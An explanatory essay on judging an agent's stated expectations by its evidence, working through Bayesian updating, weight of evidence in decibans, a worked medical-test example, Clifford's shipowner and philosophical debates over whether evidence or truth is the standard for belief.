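# Judging an agent's stated expectations by its evidence, and measuring this in language models

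## What an agent expects, what it should expect, and what happens

An expectation is a view about what is true or what will happen, formed before the answer is known. A language model, a computer program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, will state a probability for almost any event if asked. An observer can judge an expectation by what happened afterwards or by the information the agent had at the time, and these two judgments often differ. Someone who leaves the umbrella at home because of a reliable forecast of sunshine, and then gets soaked, made a reasonable prediction that turned out to be wrong.

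We need four terms to keep the verdicts separate. The *stated expectation* is what an agent says it expects, as a probability or in words. The *held expectation* is the one that guides the agent's inferences and choices. The *warranted expectation* is the expectation, or range of expectations, that the agent's evidence supports. Evidence here means the information available to the agent. The *outcome* is what turns out to be true.

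### Predictions and demands

"Expect" can express either a prediction or a demand, and evidence bears only on the prediction. "She should expect rain" means that, given the forecast and the clouds, she should think rain is likely. "We expect guests to be punctual" is a demand, which a host can make while knowing that the guests always come late.

In *The Ethics of Expectations*, the philosopher Rima Basu separates predictions from demands with a simple test. A teacher can sensibly expect students to do the reading while believing that they won't, but it sounds odd to expect rain tomorrow without believing that it will rain. The oddity arises only when the expectation is a prediction. Basu also borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a shopper carries a list and a detective follows, listing what goes into the cart. A demand is like the shopper's list, because if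 the cart doesn't match it, the shopper has made a mistake in shopping, whereas a prediction is like the detective's list, where a mismatch means the list is wrong.

Some expectations mix the two, such as a parent's "I expect you to succeed at everything you set your mind to", and we have to separate out the predictive part before asking what supports it. Predictions can also be about the past or present. Basu's examples include "I expect it rained last night", said by someone looking at a wet driveway. The medical case that follows is about the present, since the patient already has the condition or doesn't.

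### One positive test

Suppose a condition affects 1% of people. A test detects 90% of cases and gives a false positive in 9% of healthy people. A doctor knows these rates but knows nothing about a patient except that she tested positive. Given that evidence, how likely is she to have the condition?

The figures come from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, whose version concerns mammography and breast cancer. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, reports putting the question to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session. Sixty per cent of them thought the answer was 80% to 90%, and another 19% thought it was 1%. He solves the problem by counting people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have the condition, and 9 of those test positive. Of the 990 who don't have it, about 89 also test positive. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have the condition, which is 9.2%.

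Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a claim before some evidence to its probability afterward, gives the same answer. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The calculation has three steps.

1. Start from the *prior*, the probability before the test result. One person in a hundred has the condition, so the prior odds are 1:99.
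2. Find the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. A positive result has probability 0.90 if the patient has the condition and 0.09 if she does not, so the ratio is 10.
3. Multiply. The result is the *posterior*, the probability once the evidence is in:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1:99 × 10 = 10:99

Odds of 10:99 correspond to a probability of 10/109, or about 9.2%.

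The word "likelihood" is confusing here because statisticians use it for the probability of the data given the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* calls this usage unfortunate but by now unavoidable. The 90% in the example is a likelihood in this sense, since it is the chance of a positive result in someone who has the condition. The doctor wants to know how likely a patient who tests positive is to have the condition.

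So the warranted expectation is about 9%, and a doctor who says 90% has stated a different one. The expectation he holds may differ from both. Suppose a doctor has learned the formula and says 9%, but then stops looking for other explanations of the patient's symptoms and writes to her family as if the diagnosis were settled. The expectation he acts on seems to be much nearer 90%. But conduct is imperfect evidence of what someone expects, because choices depend on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Ordering a biopsy at 9% is sensible if the disease kills people who go untreated.

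The 9.2% is also relative to this doctor's evidence, not a property of the patient. Turing (2015), in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper first typeset in 2015, made the same point with the chance that Hitler would live to 70. Turing put it at 0.2 for someone who knew only that Hitler was a man, because 20% of men live that long, and at about 0.5 for someone who also knew that he was 52. Neither figure is a mistake. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *Probability in Relation to the Theory of Knowledge*, took a similar view of probability in general. He wrote that what people can take as premises varies from one person to another, but that once the premises are fixed, the conclusions stand in an objective relation to them. A colleague who has seen the patient's scan may therefore have a different warranted expectation, but two doctors with exactly the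 same information can't both be right if one says 9% and the other 90%.

### Weight of evidence

Evidence usually comes in several pieces, and multiplying many likelihood ratios is tedious. Turing and his fellow codebreakers took logarithms so that they could add instead. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the *weight of evidence*. The final log-odds are the "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence", as the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing during the war, wrote in *Weight of Evidence*. Turing's unit was the ban, named after Banbury, the town that supplied the printed stationery for the work. A tenfold likelihood ratio is one ban, or ten decibans. Good thought a deciban, a ratio of about 5 to 4, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people can perceive.

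In the medical example, the prior odds of 1:99 are about −20 decibans. The positive test adds 10, so the posterior odds are about −10 decibans, still well below even odds at zero. A negative result would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.10 to 0.91, a weight of about −9.6 decibans, and would have lowered the probability to roughly 0.1%.

It is useful to measure evidence separately from the change in probability, because the same evidence changes different priors by different amounts. The same positive result, with a weight of 10 decibans, raises a 1% prior by about 8 percentage points and a 50% prior by about 41, to 91%. Good had a related objection to measuring support by the difference between two probabilities. Going from 1/2 to 3/4 and going from 3/4 to certainty are both rises of 1/4, but nobody would say that they call for equally strong evidence.

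We can also measure the size of an agent's error by comparing the change in its log-odds with the weight of the evidence. A doctor who accepts the 1% prior and then says 90% has moved from −20 decibans to about +9.5, a shift of nearly 30, on evidence worth 10. He has treated a likelihood ratio of 10 as if it were almost 900.

Weights can simply be added only if the pieces of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. Turing stated this condition and gave the example of a man who may have died of heart failure, using facts he admitted were probably hopeless. The prior odds were 1:4, or about −6 decibans. The man died in bed, which added 4.3 decibans for heart failure. His father had died of it, which added 3.8, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which added 10. The total of 18.1 less 6 leaves 12.1 decibans, or odds of about 16:1 in favour. This sum is correct if the three facts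 are independent among men who died of heart failure, and also among men who died of something else. Otherwise, one has to calculate the weight of each new fact with the earlier ones taken as given, which is the general formula in *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019).

Independence matters a good deal in the patient's case. Suppose she takes the test again and it is positive again. If the two results are independent in Turing's sense, the odds become 100:99 and the probability is just over 50%. But if the false positives come from a harmless trait that sets off the test every time, and the test is just as consistent in people who have the condition, then the second result was bound to repeat the first whether or not she has it. In that case it has no weight, and the warranted expectation stays at 9.2%.

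Strong enough evidence can overcome a prior far smaller than 1%. In another of Turing's examples, three messages in a new kind of cipher traffic all have V in the 17th place and G in the 18th. He guessed the prior probability of a rule requiring this at about 1 in 5,000,000. The probability of all three messages having these letters by chance is 1 in 676³, about 1 in 309 million, so the posterior odds are roughly 60:1 in favour of the rule. Turing conceded that the prior was largely guesswork and that the argument was "to some extent fallacious", since it left out other possibilities, such as a pair of letters that changed from day to day. The medical example has neither problem. The evidence there gives a single number because the prior is a known rate and the patient either has the condition or does not.

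### Warranted and borne out

An expectation is borne out, roughly, if the outcome the agent considered more than 50% likely occurs. The doctor who says the patient has a 9% chance of being ill is borne out if she is healthy, and the doctor who says 90% is borne out if she is ill. Both warranted and unwarranted expectations can be borne out or fail, and Gigerenzer's 98 women with positive results show how often each combination would occur.

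| | Borne out | Not borne out |
|---|---|---|
| **Warranted** | The doctor says 9%, and the patient is healthy (89 of 98) | The doctor says 9%, and the patient has the condition (9 of 98) |
| **Unwarranted** | The doctor says 90%, and the patient has the condition (9 of 98) | The doctor says 90%, and the patient is healthy (89 of 98) |

If the patient proves ill, that does not vindicate the doctor who told her 90%, though he will probably feel that it does. Nothing in the rates or the test result supported 90%, and he would have said the same to the 89 healthy women. The doctor who told her 9% has nothing to retract, because 9% never ruled the illness out. Keynes had both cases in mind when he separated rational belief from true belief. A true belief held for a preposterous reason isn't rational, and someone can rationally think a proposition probable when it is false. Basu gives an everyday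 example of the second case, in which someone reasonably expects a meeting to end by noon and plans the day around it, but an urgent item that nobody could have foreseen makes the meeting run over.

Outcomes become useful evidence when there are many patients, because we can then check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. A single patient's outcome can't settle whether a stated probability was reasonable.

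### Clifford's shipowner

A well-known example of an unwarranted expectation comes from the mathematician William Clifford. In 1877 he described a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship was old and not well built, and it had often needed repairs. People had suggested to the owner that it might not be seaworthy, and this troubled him. But an overhaul would be expensive, so he reminded himself of all the voyages the ship had survived, trusted in Providence, and talked himself out of his doubts. The ship sank in mid-ocean, and he collected the insurance.

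Clifford, in *The Ethics of Belief*, grants that the owner was sincere. The owner's stated and held expectations agreed, since he said the ship was safe and watched her leave with a light heart. Clifford still holds him guilty, because he had "no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely and goes on to make many more voyages. He says this would reduce the owner's guilt "not one jot", and that the owner would only have avoided being found out. This second case belongs in the lower left cell of the table, where an unwarranted expectation turns out to be correct.

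Clifford's second story has the same structure. Agitators accuse members of a religious sect of stealing children, and a commission finds that the accused are innocent and that a fair inquiry would easily have shown it. Clifford then supposes that a more accurate investigation proves the accused guilty after all. He thinks this makes the agitators no more honourable, because they had no good grounds for their accusations when they made them.

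Clifford's verdict is moral, and he extends it to every belief held on insufficient evidence, however trivial. One can accept what he says about the owner's evidence without going that far. His verdict is also less exact than the one on the doctor, because the earlier voyages were some evidence that the ship was sound, and Clifford gives no rates for computing how much the repairs and warnings should have counted against them. His case rests on the owner having stifled his doubts when he could have had the ship inspected. It also assumes that the standard for belief is evidence rather than truth, which some philosophers dispute.

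Clifford considered the objection that only the owner's action was wrong, and that the owner could have been as certain as he liked provided he had the ship examined before trusting lives to her. Clifford agreed that the owner had that duty whatever he believed, but did not think it was enough, because a person who already holds a strong belief on one side can't investigate as fairly as someone in real doubt. He added that a belief with no influence on what its holder does is hardly a belief at all. A similar reason supports distinguishing held expectations from stated ones.

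Clifford judged the shipowner by how he came by his belief, which a comparison of numbers may not show. In the medical example, the false positive rate is 9% and the warranted probability happens to be 9.2%. A doctor who misunderstood the question and simply repeated the false positive rate would give almost exactly the right answer without weighing the evidence. Changing the false positive rate to 5% would reveal his mistake, because he would answer 5% when the likelihood ratio was 18 and the warranted probability about 15%.

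## Whether the standard is the evidence, the truth or the agent's own beliefs

Clifford judged the shipowner's belief by the evidence for it. Some philosophers think a belief should be judged by whether it is true, and others have judged people by what they already believe.

McHugh and Way, in *Objectivism and Perspectivism about the Epistemic Ought*, use a case called DOCTOR to contrast evidence and truth as standards for belief. A patient will die without treatment. All of his doctor's evidence indicates that drug A will cure him and drug B will kill him, but in fact B is the cure and A is lethal. The doctor should believe that A is the cure if the standard is her evidence, and that B is the cure if the standard is the truth. We can add her own beliefs as a third standard by supposing that she ignores her evidence and is sure that only a herbal tonic works. If her expectations need only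 fit what she already believes, she should expect the tonic to cure him.

### The three standards stated

Evidentialism is the view that a person's evidence determines which of her beliefs are justified. Its best-known modern defenders, Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, hold that an attitude to a proposition is justified for someone at a given time just when it fits the evidence she has at that time. The attitude can be belief, disbelief or suspended judgement. If we add that a justified belief is one that a person may hold, we get the view that McHugh and Way call Evidence-Perspectivism:

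*You may believe a proposition if and only if, and because, your evidence sufficiently supports it.*

McHugh and Way leave open what makes support sufficient. Perhaps the evidence has to make the proposition more probable than some threshold, or be evidence that you couldn't easily have had if the proposition were false. An expectation stated as a probability needs no threshold. The doctor with the 1% prior and the positive test should have a credence, or degree of belief, of about 9%.

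Oliveira (2017), in *Deontological Evidentialism, Wide-Scope, and Privileged Values*, distinguishes evidentialism about justification from the claim that people ought to follow their evidence. A critically ill patient might improve her chances by believing that she is very likely to recover. One could think that she ought to believe this, all things considered, even though her evidence doesn't support it. McHugh and Way set such benefits aside. Their "ought" and "may" depend only on epistemic reasons, which bear on whether a belief is true.

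Truth-Objectivism puts the fact in place of the evidence:

*You may believe a proposition if and only if, and because, it is true.*

McHugh and Way list Boghossian, Schroeder, Shah, Gibbard, Wedgwood, Whiting and Littlejohn as having held this view or something close to it. They state it with "may" because a rule that people ought to believe every truth would demand far too much. The view still implies that nobody ought to believe a falsehood, however good the evidence for it.

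One reason to hold this view is that people who wonder whether it will rain are trying to find out about the weather, and they fail if they end up with a false belief. Littlejohn (2013), in *The Russellian Retreat*, adds that beliefs are supposed to provide us with reasons, and that false beliefs can't do this. In DOCTOR, the belief that A is the cure would then give the doctor no real reason to prescribe A, because A isn't the cure.

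The standard of the agent's own beliefs comes mostly from ethics. Kiesewetter (2011), in *"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent*, uses the name belief-relative perspectivism for the view that a person ought to do something if and only if she ought to do it relative to her beliefs. He objects that people could then escape an obligation by failing to believe an inconvenient truth, even with overwhelming evidence for it. The same problem arises for expectations, since the doctor who trusts her tonic could defend herself by citing her conviction. Kiesewetter (2018), in *What kind of perspectivism?*, remarks that the simplest version of the view, on which we ought to do whatever we believe is best, comes close to denying that moral judgement can be wrong.

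If an expectation only had to fit the agent's other beliefs, it would fail only by being inconsistent with them. Consistency is worth checking, but consistent beliefs can have almost no support, and some may rest on an earlier mistake. The serious candidates for the standard are therefore the evidence and the truth.

### The argument from insufficient evidence

McHugh and Way give two arguments against Truth-Objectivism. One starts with cases where a proposition is true but the evidence is too weak to support either it or its denial. Suspending judgement seems right in such cases, yet Truth-Objectivism permits belief. An objectivist can reply by distinguishing what a person may believe from what it is rational or blameless to believe. On this view, believing the proposition would be irrational but still permissible because it is true.

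A case about action shows the problem with this answer. In THREE-DRUGS, which McHugh and Way adapt from Frank Jackson, a patient has a minor skin complaint. The doctor knows that one of drugs A and B will cure him and the other will kill him, but she can't tell which is which. She also knows that drug C will relieve the symptoms somewhat. The sensible choice is C. But an objectivist about action must say she ought to give whichever of A and B is the cure, so C is the only drug she can be sure is wrong. If it is irrational to do what you know you ought not to do, then giving C is irrational, which it plainly isn't. Kiesewetter argues more strongly that a rational doctor who accepted objectivism would have to rule out C and take a 50% risk of killing the patient for a 50% chance of clearing up his skin.

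The argument doesn't carry over directly to belief. Truth-Objectivism says only that you *may* believe what is true, so you may also suspend judgement. McHugh and Way therefore need a case in which someone *ought* to believe something. In their case DECISIVE, a doctor is wondering whether drug A is the cure. It is, and she has irrefutable evidence for it, so she plausibly ought to believe it. A second case, DUBITABLE, is the same except that she can't access part of the evidence and the rest is insufficient. The argument then has six steps.

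1. In DECISIVE, the doctor ought to believe that A is the cure.
2. According to objectivism, it makes no difference to what she ought to believe whether she has access to the relevant considerations.
3. DECISIVE and DUBITABLE differ only in what she has access to. So if Truth-Objectivism is true, she ought to believe that A is the cure in DUBITABLE too, and ought not to suspend judgement.
4. If she knows that Truth-Objectivism is true, she can come to know that she ought not to suspend judgement.
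5. It is irrational to do what you know you ought not to do.
6. So it would be irrational for her to suspend judgement. But on such thin evidence, suspending judgement is the rational thing to do.

Step 4 is easiest to follow if we suppose that the doctor knows a laboratory has settled the question, but she hasn't seen its report. She can't tell what she ought to believe about drug A, but she can work out that objectivism requires her to have a definite opinion, whatever the laboratory found. Without some detail like this, it is unclear how she could discover that suspending judgement was wrong, since she doesn't know that A is the cure.

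An objectivist can deny step 1 and say that nobody ever ought to believe anything. McHugh and Way find this surprising but perhaps defensible, since people may not need outright beliefs to act. She can also block step 3 by saying that truth alone makes a belief permissible, but that a belief is required only if the person has evidence for it. But it is then hard to see why facts beyond a person's reach could forbid a belief when only facts within their reach could require one.

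Some objectivists about action would reject step 5. They think it can be rational to do what you know you ought not to do if that is the only way to avoid risking something much worse. The doctor in DUBITABLE is likewise avoiding the risk of a false belief. McHugh and Way answer that people don't reason like this. Someone who suspends judgement because the risk of error is high normally concludes that she *ought* to suspend judgement. An objectivist who gives up step 5 also needs another account of why the objectivist "ought" matters.

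The truth standard does worse when we apply it to probabilities. This is a problem for denying step 1, which looks like the best of these replies, especially for someone who works with probabilities and has little use for outright belief. The patient with the positive test either has the condition or doesn't, so the only credence that matches the facts is 100% or 0%. The doctor who says 9% knows that her answer is wrong by that standard, just as the doctor in THREE-DRUGS knows that C isn't the best drug, yet 9% is the answer her evidence supports. An objectivist could instead grade credences by how close they come to the truth, without forbidding any of them. That is a reasonable way to score forecasts, but a doctor who wants a good score can still rely only on her evidence.

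### The argument from guidance

McHugh and Way's other argument concerns how people arrive at their beliefs. Someone can do something permissible without doing it *because* it is permissible. McHugh and Way say that a person believes something *permissibly* only if she believes it because it is permissible to believe.

They also need the idea of explanatorily independent evidence. This is evidence for a proposition that neither includes the proposition nor obtains because the proposition is true. Past sunrises are evidence of this kind that the sun will rise tomorrow, since tomorrow's sunrise doesn't explain them. So is the fact that someone set some wood alight, as evidence that the wood burned. A true positive on a medical test is different, because the illness brought it about. Much of the evidence for predictions is explanatorily independent, since future events don't cause past ones.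 The argument runs:

1. Explanatorily independent evidence can give someone undefeated reasons for a belief, meaning reasons that nothing outweighs or cancels.
2. Someone who reasons well from undefeated reasons thereby comes to believe permissibly.
3. So someone can reason from explanatorily independent evidence to a belief and thereby believe permissibly. (From 1 and 2)
4. According to Truth-Objectivism, whether a proposition is true settles whether you may believe it.
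5. Someone who reasons to a proposition from explanatorily independent evidence believes it because of the evidence, and not because it is true.
6. So if Truth-Objectivism is true, nobody who reasons in this way comes to believe permissibly. (From 4 and 5)
7. So Truth-Objectivism is false. (From 3 and 6)

Suppose a woman believes that the sun will rise tomorrow because it always has. Her reasoning is excellent. But if tomorrow's sunrise makes her belief permissible, she isn't responding to what makes it permissible, because the sunrise hasn't happened yet and so hasn't affected her. The objectivist has to say that her belief is permissible, but that its being permissible isn't why she holds it.

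Denying step 1 is very unattractive, since it would leave us without good reasons for many ordinary beliefs about the future. An objectivist might instead reject step 2, using the example of Jack, who has promised to meet Jill for lunch and would also enjoy it. If he goes only for the enjoyment and ignores his promise, he does what he may do, but arguably not because he may. On this view, the woman in the sunrise case may be like Jack. Her evidence is a genuine reason, but she overlooks a much weightier one, the fact that the sun will rise. McHugh and Way reply that the evidence could then never affect what anyone may believe. If the proposition was false, its falsity would defeat the evidence, and if it was true, its truth would make the evidence superfluous. Enjoyment like Jack's, by contrast, can sometimes make it all right to go. Something that can never make a difference hardly seems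 to be a reason, so the objectivist ends up denying step 1.

One could also attack step 6 by saying that it is enough to respond to good evidence that a belief is permissible. McHugh and Way disagree, because acting on evidence for a fact isn't the same as acting because of the fact. Someone who buys matches because the old ones are spent isn't buying them because the wood burned, even though the spent matches are evidence that it did. The objectivist might say instead that truth and evidence can each make the same belief permissible, so someone who responds to the evidence is responding to something that makes the belief permissible. But then the evidence is redundant whenever the proposition is true and defeated whenever it is false, which is the same difficulty as before.

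Step 2 assumes that the reasons that make a belief permissible are also the ones that guide a person in forming it. McHugh and Way defend this assumption, but acknowledge that Ralph Wedgwood has argued that nothing plays both roles. An objectivist who agrees with Wedgwood can reject step 2, and so the argument. She would still have to explain what should guide people in forming expectations, and it is hard to think of anything but their evidence that could.

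McHugh and Way don't claim that either argument is decisive. They also hold that a belief is *correct* if and only if it is true, whatever the evidence. People who are making up their minds want to be correct, and they use evidence to try to be. In DOCTOR, the belief that A is the cure is incorrect, but the doctor is permitted to hold it. She can't tell at the time that it is incorrect, because anything that showed her it was false would be new evidence.

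### Justified or only excused

Most people think well of the doctor in DOCTOR, but this may not show that her belief was justified. The philosopher Stewart Cohen based a famous argument on a similar reaction. He imagined someone whose experiences are just like ours but whose beliefs about the world are false because a demon is deceiving her. She seems as justified as we are. If she is, Cohen argued, justification can't require truth, or even a reliable way of forming beliefs. In *A Plea for Epistemic Excuses*, Littlejohn replies that our good opinion of her may show only that she has an excuse.

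He borrows a scheme from P. F. Strawson. A person has a *justification* when she had sufficient reason for what she did or believed. She has an *excuse* when she lacked sufficient reason and her rational capacities were intact, but she still doesn't deserve criticism. She has an *exemption* when those capacities were missing or impaired, as they are in infants.

Littlejohn uses exemptions to answer the common objection that the demon's victim must have more in her favour than blamelessness. B. J. C. Madison had argued this earlier, and criticises the appeal to excuses at length in *On justifications and excuses*. Philosophers who raise the objection often compare the victim with brainwashed people, who are also blameless. But on Strawson's scheme, brainwashing seems to be an exemption rather than an excuse. According to Littlejohn, an excuse requires that the person used her rational capacities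 well. Someone who pumps poisoned water to a house may have an excuse if he didn't know about the poison, but not if he was careless. So reasoning well earns an excuse, but doesn't prove that a belief was justified.

Littlejohn also argues that being rational can't be the same as being justified. His argument is abstract, but DOCTOR can illustrate it. Suppose that doctors must give the drug that cures and must not give one that kills. B is the cure, so the doctor must give B. She rationally believes that B kills, so it is rational for her to believe that she must not give it. If whatever is rational is justified, she is justified in withholding B. But she can't be justified in withholding a drug that she must give. The only other way to keep the view that being rational is the same as being justified is to insist that genuine norms never depend on anything a person could be rationally mistaken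 about. Littlejohn thinks that would leave hardly any norms, since people can have misleading evidence even about their own beliefs and pains.

The example separates reasoning well from complying with a norm. But it starts from a norm about which drug really cures, and a perspectivist would replace that with a norm about which drug the evidence supports. She also doesn't have to claim that good reasoners always comply with her norm, since McHugh and Way allow that people can have misleading evidence about what their evidence is or what it supports. So the possibility of an excuse weakens Cohen's argument without showing that truth is the standard. Littlejohn says this too, and argues separately for his own view, which is unpopular. He observes in *Objectivism and Subjectivism in Epistemology* (2018) that philosophers generally see no harm in objective norms for belief, but think it hopeless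 to make justification depend on accuracy.

Timothy Williamson defends a stricter standard, that people should believe only what they know, by distinguishing justified beliefs from excused ones. This standard is his primary norm. His secondary norm is to be disposed to follow the primary one, and his tertiary norm is to believe what someone with that disposition would believe in the same situation. A belief that satisfies the primary norm is justified, and one that satisfies only the tertiary norm, like those of the demon's victim, is excused. Williamson argues that satisfying the tertiary norm can't be enough for justification because some intuitively unjustified beliefs satisfy it. Dykstra, in *What is the tertiary norm of belief?*, replies that these beliefs don't satisfy the norm once it is stated more carefully, so Williamson needs another reason to deny that satisfying it is enough.

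A knowledge standard avoids both of McHugh and Way's arguments. The doctor in DUBITABLE isn't in a position to know that A is the cure, so she shouldn't believe it. And past sunrises can help someone know that the sun will rise. But the standard gives odd results in DOCTOR. If what the doctor ought to do depends on her evidence, she must give drug A even though she isn't permitted to believe that it is the cure. If it depends on the facts, she must give B, and is permitted to do so while believing that reliable sources say it will kill the patient.

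### Parfit's three senses

Perhaps the two sides are using "ought" in different senses. Derek Parfit distinguished three, and an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine gives his definitions for the word "wrong". An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if we knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense when it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if our beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense when it would ordinarily count as wrong if we held the beliefs that our evidence decisively supports and they were true. "Ought" has the same three senses. So the doctor who trusts her tonic ought to give B in the fact-relative sense, A in the evidence-relative sense and the tonic in the belief-relative sense, and these claims don't contradict each other.

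The definitions work poorly when people are uncertain. In Parfit's example, floodwater threatens 100 miners who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and we don't know which. Flooding one shaft has a 50% chance of saving everyone and a 50% chance of killing everyone, while flooding both will certainly save 90. Flooding both seems right, but Kiesewetter (2012) points out in *A Dilemma for Parfit's Conception of Normativity* that the belief-relative definition implies we ought to flood only the empty shaft. Our beliefs about the mine are already true, so supposing them true leaves us with what we ought to do in the fact-relative sense. The definitions are also hard to apply to probabilities, because it isn't clear what it would mean for a 9% expectation to be true.

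Defining "ought" more carefully would not settle what the doctor should do. She can consistently believe that she ought to give A relative to her evidence and ought not to give A relative to the facts, but she can't rationally intend both to give it and to withhold it. Kiesewetter concludes that she needs a single, unqualified "ought" to decide by. McHugh and Way treat belief similarly. They accept that "ought" has several senses, and ask whether the fact-relative one has any important role in thinking about what to believe.

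Parfit said that we can ignore the fact-relative sense when deciding what to do, but Kiesewetter argues that he wasn't entitled to say so. Parfit held that only facts give us reasons, and that nothing matters unless someone has a reason to care about it. He imagined a person who believes that he must run from a snake to save his life, when in fact he must stand still. Parfit concluded that this person rationally ought to run but has no reason to. So no reason supports the "ought" that guides his decision. Parfit could reply that the person *would* have a reason if his beliefs were true, and that this is enough. But the person would also have many reasons if a stranger's beliefs were true, and those don't affect what he should do. Kiesewetter doubts that Parfit can explain the difference without appealing to actual reasons.

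The Philosophers' Magazine essay also considers keeping one sense of "wrong" and stating what we take as given, as in "wrong, given only what she knew". It rejects this idea with the example of a promise. Whether a promise binds someone depends on whether she made it freely, so we can't conclude anything about what she ought to do given *only* that she promised.

This objection is weaker against expectations, because probability theory gives "given" an exact meaning. The patient has a 9.2% chance of being ill given the positive result, the error rates and the 1% prior. The question would have no answer given only the positive result, much as with the promise, but stating the rest of the information fixes that. Distinguishing the senses therefore removes much of the conflict, since "9% on this doctor's evidence" and "100% given that the patient is ill" can both be right. The distinction doesn't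 settle which figure the doctor should report, but she can't base her answer on the patient's being ill if she doesn't know it.

### Correcting, appraising and blaming

To correct a prediction, we compare it with the truth, or with better information if we don't know the truth. A colleague who knows that B is the cure in DOCTOR should say so at once, even if the doctor's belief fits her evidence well. Kiesewetter considers such advice part of the most serious challenge to perspectivism about action. If an informed colleague tells the doctor in THREE-DRUGS that she ought to give A, he seems to be right, although her evidence up to then favours C. Kiesewetter's solution depends on the time at which an "ought" applies. The problem is milder for expectations because the advice is new evidence. If the doctor has reason to trust her colleague, her warranted expectation changes when she hears it.

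We need to judge a reasoner by their evidence. If we judged by the truth instead, someone who made a lucky guess that the patient was ill would do better than the doctor who worked out a 9% chance of illness, and nobody could judge either of them until the diagnosis was certain. The agent's own beliefs can help us find a mistake. The doctor who expects her tonic to work draws a sensible conclusion from what she believes about tonics, so her mistake is in that belief.

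Someone can hold that obligation depends on the facts without holding that blame does. In an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, Billy comes home at nine and flips the switch in his hallway, as he does every evening. Through a series of coincidences that nobody could have predicted, this releases electricity in the house next door and badly burns Alice. Thomson thinks Billy was morally obligated not to flip the switch, whereas T. M. Scanlon thinks flipping it was permissible. But it is fairly uncontroversial, as Kiesewetter says, that Billy isn't to blame.

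Blame can also depend on what people believed they were doing. In one case in The Philosophers' Magazine, someone throws a baby's candy into the dirt for fun, not knowing that it is poisoned. He saves the child's life but still deserves criticism for selfishness. In another, he notices a label saying that the candy is poisonous to infants but fails to conclude that the baby is in danger, and his fault is ignoring his evidence. Clifford's shipowner was at fault partly because he failed to gather evidence.

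## Mistaken inference

Mistaken inference means reaching a conclusion, or a degree of confidence, that one's evidence doesn't support. The doctor who gives a patient with a positive test a 90% chance of being ill makes this mistake. Unlike Clifford's shipowner, he already has everything he needs to work out the right figure, which is 9.2%.

### Five mistakes with one test result

The doctor has prior odds of 1:99 and a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 10. He can still go wrong in at least five ways.

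| Mistake | What the doctor does | His answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooking evidence | Forgets the positive result and stays at the prior odds of 1:99 | 1% |
| Neglecting the base rate | Starts from even odds instead of 1:99, and reaches 10:1 | 91% |
| Misjudging the likelihood ratio | Misremembers the false positive rate as 5%, which makes the ratio 18 | 15% |
| Counting one item twice | Multiplies by 10 for the laboratory report, and by 10 again for a letter that mentions the same result | 50% |
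| Miscalculating | Reaches odds of 10:99 and reads them as the probability 10/99 | 10% |

Neglecting the base rate causes the largest error here. In Turing's units, it makes the doctor's estimate 20 decibans too high, which is the size of the prior he left out, while counting the result twice makes it 10 too high. Which mistake is worse depends on the case. If half of all such patients had the condition, a doctor who ignored the base rate would correctly say 91%, while one who counted the result twice would say 99%.

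It is easy to count the same evidence twice without noticing. Few doctors would count one laboratory report twice, but a report, a referral letter and a nurse's note that all mention the same result can feel like three pieces of evidence.

A wrong answer doesn't always identify the mistake behind it. Most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists chose 80% to 90%, and some of them may have taken the 90% detection rate for the probability that a woman with a positive result is ill, without ever thinking about a prior. A false positive rate of 30% would distinguish this mistake from starting at even odds, which would give 75%, while repeating the detection rate would still give 90%. A doctor who says 50% may have counted the result twice, or he may have misread the false positive rate as 0.9%, which makes the likelihood ratio 100. To find out, we need to see his working or ask him about several cases.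 The same problem arises when an evaluator tries to locate such errors in a language model.

### Sound inference from misleading evidence

People can also form false beliefs without making any of these mistakes. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, points out that we are fallible both because our evidence is limited and because we make mistakes in reasoning about it. Someone who becomes less confident of sunshine after seeing an updated forecast may have reasoned well from the evidence she had before. But if she becomes less confident because she learns that her weather predictions are always too optimistic, she has found a fault in her own reasoning.

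Of the 98 women who test positive, 89 are healthy, so their results are misleading evidence. A doctor who raises his expectation of illness from 1% to 9.2% for one of these healthy women reasons correctly but moves further from the truth. A colleague who forgets the result stays at 1% and is closer to the truth through a mistake. The first doctor can improve his answer only by getting more evidence, such as a scan, while his colleague should start by rereading the file.

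Overlooking evidence is a mistake only if the agent has the evidence. If the laboratory never sent the doctor the result, 1% is the right answer.

### Having good reasons and using them

Someone can reach a well-supported conclusion by bad reasoning. Philosophers call a proposition *propositionally justified* for a person when she has good enough reasons to believe it, whether or not she uses them. Her belief is *doxastically justified* when she holds it in a justified way. Turri's *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification* gives the example of two jurors who paid close attention to a murder trial. The evidence gives both good reason to believe that the defendant is guilty, and both believe it. Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence and Miss Not because he looks suspicious, so only Miss Knowit's belief is doxastically justified.

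The jurors base their beliefs on different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. A warranted expectation corresponds to propositional justification, so a doctor can state the warranted 9% without reasoning well or basing it on his evidence.

Suppose a doctor tries to use Bayes' rule but makes two mistakes. He converts the 1% prior into odds of 1:999 instead of 1:99, and he counts the positive result twice. His posterior odds are 100:999, or a probability of 9.1%. This is close to the correct answer because each mistake shifts his result by about 10 decibans, in opposite directions. The mistakes would have been evident after a negative result, when both would have lowered his answer. He would have said about 1 in 83,000, when the warranted probability was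 about 1 in 900.

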